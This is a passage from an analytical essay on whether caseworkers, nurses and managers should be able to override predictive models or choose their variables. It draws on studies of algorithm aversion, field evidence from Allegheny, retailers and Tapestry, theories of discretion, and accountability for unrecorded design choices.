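In experiments so far, people use a model more when they can adjust its predictions, but having a say over its variables seems to make little difference. If letting nurses remove variables did make them more willing to use a model, a hospital could accept a small loss of accuracy, since a good model doesn't help patients if nurses ignore it. Whether staff also make better decisions depends on whether they know something the model lacks, and on how much weight they give that knowledge.

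### Choosing variables and adjusting predictions

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a model even when it predicts better than people do. Researchers have tried to reduce it by giving users a say in how analysts build the model (process control) and in what happens to its predictions (outcome control). Choosing variables is a form of process control.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated an earlier study of outcome control and added versions in which participants could change the model's inputs or choose its training algorithm. Choosing the algorithm made people less averse to the model, but changing the inputs did not. Combining outcome control with control over how the model was built worked no better than either alone.

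The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites for paid online tasks. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the earlier findings on outcome control. In a workshop version of the paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, they discuss how hard it is to replicate such studies with online workers. Their result on inputs also needs to be replicated.

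The result on choosing the algorithm fits some older forecasting research. According to the review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who can choose the forecasting model may be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best one.

Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, examined whether it matters who chose a model's variables. They asked 216 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether the patient had cardiovascular disease in 20 medical cases and whether the home team had won in 20 football matches. Participants saw 12 facts about each patient or match and made a first decision. If a model that used six of those facts disagreed with them, they saw its answer and could switch. Each correct decision earned them 20 pence.

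Of the participants, 109 could say who should select the model's six variables, once for each subject. They asked for an expert and an algorithm together in 47.7% of choices, an expert alone in 32.1% and an algorithm alone in 20.2%. Participants switched to the model's answer in about 45% of the 2,669 disagreements, and neither the selection method nor the chance to choose it had a significant effect on how often they switched.

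The six variables were the same under every method, so that everyone would get the same advice. The experiment therefore tested the effect of people's beliefs about who chose the variables, and can't show how they would react to a model with visibly different ones. It is still a reason not to rely on staff surveys, because employees may say they want their own experts to choose the variables and then follow the model no more often than before.

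Outcome control has a much clearer effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly, so they seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated this with a new task. They asked 280 online participants to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using six variables such as temperature and time of day. They offered participants a model and explained that its predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average. When participants had to take the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, 51.1% used the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

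The average error was 128 bikes among people who couldn't change the predictions, 110 among those who could change them a little, and 100 among those who saw every prediction and could change it freely. All three groups did worse than the model's stated average of 80. Control over the predictions helped mainly by getting more people to use the model, since most departures from its predictions made estimates less accurate. However, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

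Half of the participants also saw charts of how each variable affected the predictions. Among people who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the charts used it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The contrast may arise because adjusting a prediction lets people correct the case in front of them. Choosing a variable changes a calculation they never see, and they may not notice any difference in the result.

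### What online participants can show about employees

Online experiments isolate the effect of control well because the researchers assign people to groups at random, give everyone comparable cases and know the right answers. A job centre can seldom meet all three conditions.

But the participants differ from employees in ways that matter for control over variables. They spend half an hour or less on the task and never meet anyone their decisions affect. Few people would morally object to the variables they work with, such as humidity in a model that predicts bike rentals. A caseworker who thinks it wrong to hold a drinking problem against a client might well use a tool more after someone removes that variable, and these experiments couldn't have detected it. That possibility should be taken seriously because the Colorado screeners sometimes ignored a score altogether when they thought the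 model was wrong.

Online participants also have no experience of the cases, so the experiments probably understate what a good caseworker could add. Participants are free to ignore the model, whereas an employee may have a manager who counts how often she does so. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that giving people a say over variables doesn't automatically make them use a model, but weak evidence about staff who have a specific objection to one variable.

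### Adding information or counting it twice

Suppose the manager of the invented job centre bans missed appointments from the model, but the caseworkers can still see them in each client's file. A caseworker who takes them into account might improve the prediction by adding information the model lacks, or worsen it by counting again what the model already captures through a proxy.

In the earlier two-variable example, months since the last job (*X*₁) and missed appointments (*X*₂) correlate at 0.6. After the ban, the refitted model predicts each client's time out of work as 0.5·*X*₁. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) is 0.75, compared with 1 for predicting the average for everyone.

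The caseworker knows from experience that people who miss more appointments stay out of work longer. The correlation is 0.4, so she adds 0.4·*X*₂ to the model's score. That would be the right weight if she had nothing else to go on. But the model's weight on months since the last job already reflects some of what missed appointments would have told it, and her correction raises the error to 0.83. For any weight *w* that she might add, the error is

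$$\text{error} = 0.75 - 2w\,(r_2 - r_1 r_{12}) + w^2$$

The bracketed term is the part of the link between missed appointments and the outcome that the model doesn't already capture. Here it is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. It would be 0.4 if the two variables were uncorrelated.

| Weight the caseworker adds to missed appointments | Error if the variables correlate at 0.6 | Error if they are uncorrelated |
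|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

With correlated variables, the caseworker improves on the model only if her weight is between 0 and 0.2, and even the best weight, 0.1, lowers the error by just 0.01. With uncorrelated variables, a weight of 0.4, which raised the error when the variables were correlated, lowers it to 0.59.

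A caseworker can't tell from a client's file which column applies. She would need to know how closely missed appointments are related to everything the model uses, and staff easily misjudge such things, as the Allegheny screeners did when they guessed wrongly about the effect of extra children. A weight of 0.1 helps in both columns, so a caseworker who doesn't know which one applies should probably adjust the score by much less than her experience suggests.

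An organisation can also use an algorithm to learn how to weight people's judgement against the model's predictions. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes this method, called Human-Guided Learning. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, it produced more accurate forecasts than either letting people adjust the output or using their judgement as a model input. The job centre could try something similar, but only if caseworkers wrote their judgements down, which the Danish caseworkers were unwilling to do.

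### Correcting a faulty score

A technical fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool let researchers see how staff handle wrong scores. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the fault caused it to receive some incorrect values, often a zero where the family's records held something else. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data, from January 2015 to December 2017, covered 11,802 referrals in which screeners had a real choice.

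The screeners used the tool even though they had no say over its variables. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the referrals it would have marked for mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Part of that rise must come from the rule that a supervisor has to approve any exception.

Screeners also followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all referrals the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

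Social workers' later decisions suggest that the screeners were right. More than half of the investigated families with those underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same score range. The social workers don't see the score, so their decisions are a partly independent check.

Later changes to the records may also explain some of the pattern. The recalculated scores used records in which staff might since have identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation leads to such a change, it can raise the recalculated score and make the screener's decision look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

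The screeners had three advantages: they had heard the call, could look up the correct values in the county's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

The screeners were also repairing a broken model, which is easier than improving a working one. A fault that wipes out a variable leaves the other weights unchanged. In the job centre example, deleting missed appointments without refitting would leave the weight on months since the last job at 0.41, and a caseworker could then improve the score by adding any weight up to 0.31. After a refit, the limit is 0.2. The screeners' success is therefore good evidence that staff can replace information a model has lost by accident, but weaker evidence that they can do so when an analyst has removed a variable on purpose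 and refitted the model.

### Overriding a stock forecast

*Human in the Loop* (Choi, Forker and colleagues, 2022) studies a more routine decision, where it is easier to test who was right. A car-parts retailer has to choose which of its nearly half a million parts to stock in each store, and an average store has room for about 25,000. A model picks the parts most likely to sell, and a handful of managers can overrule it.

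The researchers' summary in FM magazine, *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, reports that managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations in one product category. They made the right decision in 53% of all cases. In 38% they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they failed to step in when they might have helped.

About four in five overrides were therefore mistakes. If the model's recommendation was right whenever a manager wrongly overrode it, accepting every recommendation would have been right in about 80% of cases instead of 53%. This estimate is rough because the correct decision may sometimes have been an override in the opposite direction.

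The researchers found that managers did improve decisions on parts with volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide. They argue that discretion is also more valuable for new parts, which have little sales history. Managers overrode the model more often in both cases, but only slightly. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, a difference of two or three percentage points at these override rates. The managers seem to have known where their judgement was useful, but they overrode the model almost as often elsewhere.

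Pressure from independent store owners also affected managers' decisions. These owners were careful with cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for the company's own stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary by the accountancy bodies behind the research, adds that specialist analysts made worse decisions than generalists. It links the value of intervention to how well people can gather varied information that the model can't capture.

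An experiment at another parts retailer had a better result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts that the company's inventory algorithm used as inputs. In the study, which covered 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers, this raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. They also found that a more accurate forecast did not necessarily bring a higher profit. An error on a part with a large profit margin presumably costs more than the same error on a cheap one.

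When a merchant corrects the sales forecast for a part, the algorithm still works out what to do with the corrected number, so the merchant has one less thing to guess. But the two studies don't establish that staff should change a model's inputs rather than its outputs, because the type of override may not explain the difference in results. The studies took place at retailers with different systems, and one measured correct stocking decisions while the other measured profits.

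Results from a recent experiment in government also support human discretion. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their lists of cases from a manager or an algorithm. Assignment by algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Adding a suggested completion date to a case, which left the decisions to staff, raised that share by about 4 points. Managers presumably know things about their analysts that the algorithm's data doesn't include. However, the experiment did not test what happens when a manager corrects the algorithm.

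### When staff can see the variables

Staff can object to a variable only if they know the model uses it, but that knowledge may also encourage bad overrides. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares two models at a fashion company. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. The company's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store.

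For half of these decisions, allocators got a recommendation from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they got one from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow. When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the machine learning model's recommendations more often and did better with them, although the two models performed similarly. Overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves and lower sales and revenue.

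The researchers also held 31 interviews with 14 employees. When the simple model recommended something surprising, allocators invented an explanation of how its inputs had led to the result, then adjusted the recommendation accordingly. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting", and it could easily lead to double counting. If a shop window display has raised sales for three weeks, the average already includes its effect, so an allocator who sends extra stock because of the display counts it again.

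*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) uses another field experiment to argue that when an explanation lists the variables behind a prediction, people read it as an account of causes, and their earlier beliefs about those causes influence the decision.

But the opaque model at Tapestry had another advantage, because the allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues think peer involvement and the difficulty of questioning the model worked together, so their experiment can't show how much effect opacity had by itself. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined many experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. They found that changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest effect, about half a standard deviation. One approach they consider promising is to tell people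 how many others found the algorithm useful.

This may explain why it made no difference to Kornowicz and Thommes's participants whether an expert had chosen the variables. An unnamed expert in an online task is much less persuasive than a colleague whose judgement people already respect. An organisation that wants staff to use a model might therefore do better to involve a few trusted caseworkers in choosing the variables, and tell the other staff it has done so, than to ask everyone to vote.

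### From single cases to variables

In most of the field evidence, staff overrode a model's outputs. The stocking managers and the allocators changed individual recommendations but removed no variables from the models. The Allegheny screeners also made decisions on individual referrals, though in effect they were restoring lost variables. Only the merchants studied by Kesavan and colleagues changed what went into a model, and they changed values for particular products without removing a variable for all products.

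Someone who is good at output overrides may still be bad at choosing variables. The Allegheny staff who discounted a jailed father's convictions were judging one family, but whether the tool should ignore fathers' convictions altogether depends on thousands of families they have never met. If Dawes was right that people choose variables better than they combine them, staff might be better at variable overrides than at output overrides, but none of these field studies tests that.

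Double counting is mainly a risk when staff override a model's outputs. Refitting the model after a variable override avoids it, because nobody has to guess the new weights. But if caseworkers can still see the variable and make the final decision, a single variable override can lead to hundreds of output overrides.

Banning missed appointments from the model could then make them count against clients far more, which is the opposite of what the manager wanted. With both variables in the model, clients whose missed appointments are one standard deviation above average get a prediction 0.40 standard deviations longer than the average client's. If the manager bans the variable and caseworkers add it back with a weight of 0.4, the difference grows to 0.70. To prevent this, the centre would have to hide missed appointments from the people who make the decision, or persuade them that the ban is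 right.

Store owners' influence probably carries over to variables. If people with a financial interest can push managers into bad decisions about single products, they can also push for a variable that suits them. If they succeeded, that variable would affect every case.

### When caseworkers disagree

Even staff who are right on average can make decisions less reliable if they disagree. Suppose half of the caseworkers add 0.4·*X*₂ to the score because they think missed appointments are a bad sign. The other half subtract 0.2·*X*₂ because they blame the buses and think clients who miss appointments are being treated too harshly. The average weight is 0.1, which is the best possible, but every caseworker's predictions have an error of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the model alone.

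The prediction for a client whose missed appointments are two standard deviations above average would differ by 1.2 standard deviations depending on who handled the file. That is unfair to clients even if nobody is biased against any group.

If two caseworkers from opposite camps scored each client and the centre averaged their scores, their mistakes would cancel out and the error would fall to 0.74. This would take twice as much staff time, and it wouldn't help if both caseworkers erred in the same direction.

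Banning a variable at the design stage avoids this kind of disagreement, provided that caseworkers don't put it back. Every client then gets a score from the same formula, with an error of 0.75. The centre might therefore do better with a slightly worse model that everyone uses the same way than with a better one that each caseworker corrects differently. But a mistaken ban affects every client, and the mistake won't average out.

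Variable overrides made while the model is in use can be just as inconsistent. If one team leader switches off the missed-appointments variable and another leaves it on, the woman in the job centre's first example gets coaching from one team but not the other, even though her file is the same.

Research on American judges suggests that such differences matter in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies of bail decisions in which risk scores reduced jailing less than reformers had hoped, or not at all. They report a consensus that this is largely because judges vary widely in how closely they follow the scores. They also summarise a 2019 paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns widened the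 racial gap in who went to jail. Differences between decision makers don't necessarily cancel out across the population, because some groups more often come before judges who depart from the score.

Even on a trivial task, older people were less likely to switch to the model's answer. In Kornowicz and Thommes's study, each additional year of age lowered the chance of switching by 0.36 percentage points, so a 55-year-old would have been about 11 points less likely to switch than an otherwise similar 25-year-old.

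The job centre could measure how inconsistent its caseworkers are in an afternoon, whereas it has to wait a year to find out whether their predictions were right. It would give ten caseworkers the same 50 old files and model scores, ask each for a final prediction on every client, and measure how much the ten answers differ. A wide spread would show that the result depends heavily on the caseworker. A narrow spread would be less informative, because ten caseworkers who all add 0.4·*X*₂ agree perfectly and all have an error of 0.83.

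## What gives staff the authority to choose variables?

The authority to decide individual clients' cases does not include the authority to decide which facts a model may use for all clients. Deleting a variable before a model goes into use determines what the model can consider for every later client, so it is more like making a rule than deciding a case. Whether a caseworker or manager may make such a rule depends on her discretion, which is the freedom that rules leave an official or employee to choose among courses of action.

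### Weak and strong discretion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only where the surrounding rules leave a space. *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) distinguishes weak discretion, which lets a person apply someone else's standard, from strong discretion, which also lets them choose the standard.

Suppose the invented job centre tells caseworkers to offer coaching to clients who are "likely to struggle". A caseworker has weak discretion because she must use her judgement to identify those clients. She also has weak discretion, in a slightly different sense, if nobody can reverse her decision. She would have strong discretion if the manager gave her five coaching places to hand out as she thought best. Even then, people could fairly criticise her for giving all five to her friends, because ordinary standards of reason and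 fairness would still apply.

A caseworker who decides that postcode reveals little about one particular client is using weak discretion, because she is still asking whether that client is likely to struggle. A manager needs strong discretion to rule out postcode even though it predicts who will struggle, because she is choosing part of the standard herself.

In *Street-level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) focused on what teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public do in practice, more than on what they are allowed to do. Their employers expect them to respond to each person individually but give them too many cases, too little money and vague goals. They cope by inventing routines, and Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, if every caseworker at the job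 centre offers coaching only to clients who ask twice, that is the centre's policy, whatever the official criteria are.

Lipsky's account explains how staff come to make policy but doesn't show that they have the authority to make it. Chang and Brewer (2022) add that Lipsky thought discretion came from coping with administrative dilemmas, not from officials' own values. That fits a caseworker who skips a field because she has six minutes per client better than it fits the Danish caseworkers who kept words like "heavy" out of the files on moral grounds. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris (2004) read Lipsky as also recognising that staff make room for their own values and interests.

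### Why more rules need not mean less discretion

Evans and Harris argue that writing more rules to limit staff discretion can increase it instead, because staff have to decide which rule applies and what it means. For example, if a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital, a British social worker might treat this as a refusal of necessary treatment, which falls under one law, or as a request for help at home, which falls under another.

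Strict criteria also give staff a reason to stretch them. Evans and Harris cite research in which assessors had an incentive to rate elderly clients as more dependent so that the clients would qualify for a service. The American caseworkers raised children's scores on the CANS assessment in much the same way. A rule about variables would leave similar gaps. If the job centre banned "health data" from its model, someone would still have to decide whether a record of sick notes is health data or attendance data.

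Other researchers think discretion has shrunk. David Howe, Evans and Harris's main opponent, argued that managers and legislation determine everything in social work except matters of style. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, which draws mainly on studies of teachers and social workers, concludes that front-line staff have much less influence through their own rules than they once did. Evans and Harris accept that managers have tried to tighten control, but reply that discretion comes in degrees and that managers' intention to remove it doesn't prove they have succeeded.

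They also deny that discretion is good in itself. A vague rule lets staff respond to needs that nobody foresaw, but it also lets politicians blame staff when something goes wrong. Staff may even pretend they have no discretion so that they aren't blamed for a painful choice. A caseworker who tells a client "the computer decided" may be doing this.

### How automation moved discretion to designers

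Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had a great deal of discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how these officials assessed each student individually, using whatever facts they thought relevant. Officials decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education.

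Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and each time the organisation automated a step, it had to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 turned the staff into form processors, who typed in students' answers while the computer made the decisions. Later, students began entering their own data, and the agency linked its system to those of other authorities, such as the tax office.

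Bovens and Zouridis call the first kind of organisation a street-level bureaucracy, the second a screen-level bureaucracy and the last a system-level bureaucracy. They argue that discretion moved to the people who design the system, because someone has to define vague terms before a computer can apply them. For example, the designers of the student finance system had to translate the scheme for travel expenses into software, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis describe such work as the "drafting and composing of the rules themselves".

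They limit this argument to large agencies that handle thousands of routine cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether it extends to work such as teaching or nursing. The systems they studied applied written rules, whereas predictive models learn from past cases, which probably gives their designers even more freedom. Someone who programs a grants system interprets criteria already in the law, but an analyst can add postcode to a model because it predicts well, even if no law mentions it.

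### Do front-line overrides bring discretion back?

Bovens and Zouridis argue that front-line discretion disappears in agencies that no longer have front-line staff to enter data or decide cases. Staff who override variables still do at least one of these tasks, so their offices are at most screen-level bureaucracies, and their overrides do not contradict the argument.

Predictive models do, however, give staff a new way to influence a model's design. A clerk who altered a student's form in 1986 changed only that student's grant, but a caseworker who records a missed appointment as "rescheduled" changes one client's score and also the data that an analyst may use to fit the next model. Her influence is small, and she can't steer it because she doesn't know what other caseworkers enter or what weight the program will calculate.

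Overrides in planning meetings support Bovens and Zouridis's argument, which counts legal policy staff as well as IT experts among those who gained discretion. The French company's lawyers needed a say in the design of its models to keep gender out of them, but they didn't need programming skills.

### Deciding a case and making a rule

When a caseworker offers coaching to a client with a score of 12%, that doesn't change anyone else's score. But if the manager deletes postcode from the job centre's formula without refitting the model, the sum falls by 0.40 for everyone in the high-unemployment districts. Those who would have scored between 30% and about 39% drop below the cutoff and get no coaching, including the woman from the first example, whose score falls from 38% to 29%. The manager hasn't seen that woman's file, and most of the people the deletion will affect haven't lost their jobs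 yet.

Deleting a variable doesn't settle who gets coaching, because the other variables still count. It resembles a rule of evidence, which tells a court what it may consider but not what to conclude. The argument that staff need a separate mandate for it runs:

1. Case discretion is authority to decide individual cases by applying standards that someone else has set.
2. Deleting a variable at the design stage settles whether a fact will count in every later case.
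3. Settling that question means setting a standard.
4. Authority to apply standards does not include authority to set them.
5. So staff who delete a variable need a mandate that case discretion does not give them.

Deleting a variable may not always set a standard. Suppose the ministry has told the centre to find the clients most likely to stay unemployed. A manager who drops a field because caseworkers fill it in too late is only following that instruction, not overriding a variable. She would be overriding one if she dropped postcode even though it predicts well, because she would be adding an aim of her own, such as not judging people by where they live, to the ministry's.

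Caseworkers also set standards, since their routines become policy, as Lipsky argued, but a caseworker can abandon a routine as soon as she meets a client it doesn't suit. After a manager deletes postcode from a model, nobody considers whether it should have counted for each new client.

The claim that authority to apply standards doesn't include authority to set them also has exceptions. Judges in common law countries do both, because their rulings in individual cases bind later courts. But their legal systems openly give them both powers, and few job descriptions give caseworkers both. Under this argument, non-technical staff could therefore override variables only if their authority to do so came from something other than their casework, such as a statute or a written delegation from the head of the agency.

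### Knowledge, ethics and the designers' own mandate

Staff who know things the designers don't should be heard, but their knowledge doesn't give them authority over questions it doesn't settle, such as whether a model may use a patient's race. A nurse who knows why asthma patients survived pneumonia can prevent a dangerous mistake. It would be absurd to ignore her because she isn't on a committee, and her knowledge may even be a reason for the hospital to stop using the model while someone checks.

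Staff can also be confident about a variable without knowing how well it predicts an outcome. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in British and American children's services about algorithmic tools, some of which were not yet in regular use. Nine were willing to combine a tool's advice with their own judgement, but seven of those nine also showed signs of bias. When Snow described a boy whom the tool rated low risk apart from poor school attendance, several said they would treat him as high risk because they already believed that poor attendance went with bad outcomes. Snow considers this irrational. The practitioners may have been right, since interviews can't show how well attendance predicts abuse, but they couldn't have known from experience alone that the tool gave it too little weight.

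Professional ethics is another possible source of authority. In *The Moral Economy of Street-Level Policy Work*, Evans (2014) argues that professional commitments and values help explain how staff carry out policy. A social worker whose code requires confidentiality has a good reason not to type a client's diagnosis into a database, even if her manager wants it there. However, she can obey the code by refusing to enter the diagnosis, and it does not require her to delete a diagnosis field that other staff fill in lawfully. The argument also applies only to staff whose profession has such a code, and most of the Danish caseworkers were not trained social workers.

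It is harder to answer the reply that designers often have no clearer mandate than staff. An analyst may put postcode into a model because it reduced the error, even though no one authorised her to judge people by where they live. Bovens and Zouridis found that the Dutch agencies changed gradually, and that politicians approved new laws and computers along the way but never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

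This reply shows that adding a variable needs a mandate as much as removing one does, but it doesn't give the caseworkers a mandate that the analyst lacks. If neither has one, someone who does should settle the dispute, and postcode shouldn't stay in the model just because it is already there.

### When those who introduce a system want something else

Staff may also misunderstand what a variable is for. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who introduces a system to achieve goals for society, from practical decision-makers, who make the final decision about each person. In its main example, an employment service introduces a system to reduce unemployment, and caseworkers review the system's recommendations. Suppose the service included postcode to direct more coaching to poor districts.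 A caseworker who discounted postcode because they saw it as discrimination would take coaching away from the people the service wanted to help.

If caseworkers can depart from the recommendations whenever they like, the ministry no longer controls the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that even if the ministry limits the number of departures, it can still choose the wrong algorithm for its goals if it ignores how caseworkers will behave.

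An experiment on 506 records of Boston housing data illustrates the problem. The models predicted whether homes in an area were worth more or less than the median. Penalties discouraged the models from favouring areas according to their share of Black residents or their property tax rate, and the size of each penalty represented how much the strategic decision-maker cared about that form of fairness. A wide range of penalties led to decisions that differed in no more than 1% of cases. A practical decision-maker who changed just 1% of decisions could therefore replace the intended values with quite different ones, although the change may not matter much if both sets of values lead to the same decision 99% of the time.

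Tschiatschek and colleagues also argue that local decision-makers can't achieve a goal for the whole population without coordinating. Their experiment on this point is weak, because the strategies they compared were right only 45% to 55% of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time. But the argument is sound, as an invented example with two offices shows.

| | Women coached | Men coached | Chance of coaching |
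|---|---|---|---|
| City office | 150 of 300 | 50 of 100 | 50% for both |
| Rural office | 10 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 10% for both |
| Both offices | 160 of 400 | 80 of 400 | 40% for women, 20% for men |

Each office treats men and women equally, but women are twice as likely to get coaching overall because more of them live near the office with more places. Neither office could discover this from its own files. Someone who deletes a variable to make outcomes fairer between groups therefore needs figures from all the offices, which a caseworker can rarely see.

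Tschiatschek and colleagues say that only the strategic decision-maker should have the power to set long-term goals. This is persuasive when the decision-maker is a minister who answers to a parliament, but much less so when it is a software supplier or an official who chose the goals without asking anyone.

### Three ways to ignore a postcode

Suppose the job centre has 20 caseworkers, and its tool shows each client's score with and without postcode. Every year, 200 clients from high-unemployment districts score between 30% and 39%, so they get coaching only because of their postcode. Each caseworker sees ten of these clients a year.

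A caseworker's discretion over individual cases lets her ignore postcode for a man whose brother has promised him a job, because she has judged that he is unlikely to stay unemployed. If she ignores postcode for all ten clients on principle, she has adopted a private rule that her discretion doesn't really cover, and her clients lose coaching that a colleague would have given them. She can still make an exception for the next client, and the other 190 clients are unaffected.

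If the whole office agrees to ignore the variable, all 200 clients lose coaching. This is fairer in one respect, because the outcome no longer depends on which caseworker a client sees, but consistency doesn't make the agreement legitimate. Evans and Harris discuss an audit of 307 cases in which assessors had used a scoring matrix very consistently, and ask whether the assessors had consistently followed the policy or bent it.

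An agency can give an office the power to make internal policy rules, but staff can't create that power by agreeing among themselves over lunch. Bovens and Zouridis explain that under Dutch law, an official must still ask in every case whether to apply even a valid internal rule. The caseworkers should have taken their objection to whoever decides what the model may use.

If the manager has postcode deleted from the model, the same 200 clients risk losing their places, though some will keep them if the analyst refits the model and missed appointments gain weight. The manager is more likely than the caseworkers to have a mandate, but she also needs a clearer one, because the caseworkers may no longer have a score that includes postcode for comparison. Her seniority isn't enough, because authority to run an office and spend its budget doesn't obviously include authority to decide which facts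 count in assessing the unemployed.

In a public body, the authority to choose variables has to come from the law. Bovens and Zouridis write that officials in continental Europe need a legal basis for what they do, and that the law must give them a standard to apply. If the law lists the criteria for coaching and postcode is among them, the manager can't delete it. If the law only requires the centre to help people at risk of long-term unemployment, it leaves the method open, and the agency could authorise the manager to choose the variables. She could then reasonably give up some accuracy for fairness, if her mandate lets her weigh the two.

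*Administrative Law and Bureaucratic Autonomy* argues that law and politics always limit civil servants' autonomy, which leaves the questions of how much discretion there is and who can use it. At the job centre, the caseworkers and the manager may agree completely about postcode and still not know who can use that discretion.

### Private employers

A private employer can generally choose its hiring criteria unless a law forbids them. MultiCo, for example, needed no statute to score applicants on how well they switched between tasks. A manager there gets her authority from the company, so she can choose variables only if the company has left that choice to her. If she chooses them without that authority, she wrongs her employer, but a rejected applicant usually can't complain on that ground. He has to show that using the variable broke another rule, such as a ban on discrimination.

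This difference makes sense as long as applicants can go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes one company's criteria can apply to another, while an unemployed person usually can't pick a different job centre. The difference makes less sense if most employers in an industry buy the same hiring software, because a variable that one supplier adds or removes affects applicants almost everywhere. It makes no sense if a government pays a private company to run its job centres, because the clients still can't go elsewhere. The company's managers should therefore need the same mandate to delete the postcode variable as the officials they replaced.

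## Who answers for a choice of variables that nobody recorded?

Usually nobody answers for an unrecorded choice of variables, because the people who could demand an explanation don't know about the choice. If a decision about a client turns out badly, they question whoever signed it.

Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum. The forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. The forum might be a court, an auditor, a newspaper or the actor's own boss.

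Suppose the manager of the invented job centre phones the analyst and gets him or her to remove missed appointments from the model. The woman whose score falls from 38% to 25% gets no coaching, and a year later she complains to an ombudsman.

| Part of accountability | What the ombudsman needs | What he has |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person who decided | An analyst who thinks "someone in management" rang |
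| Forum | A reason to ask about missed appointments | A score of 25%, correctly calculated |
| Explanation | The manager's reasons at the time | Whatever she remembers, or would now like to have meant |
| Consequences | A duty that the manager failed to meet | No rule about who may delete a variable |

The second row describes the most harmful case. The ombudsman could probably find the manager by asking around, but nothing in the woman's file gives him a reason to ask. If he did, he would have to rely on people's memories, which can conflict. Two people on the Brazilian project each remembered proposing the same list of categories.

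### Many hands and the nearest person

Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He argued for judging officials by what each of them contributed and knew, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone equally. That takes evidence of who contributed what. At the job centre, each person can offer a defence that may be true: the lawyer only pointed out a risk, the manager took legal advice, the analyst did as she was told, and the caseworker went by the score.

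In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame in automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what the system did. In her account, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Case studies like these show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

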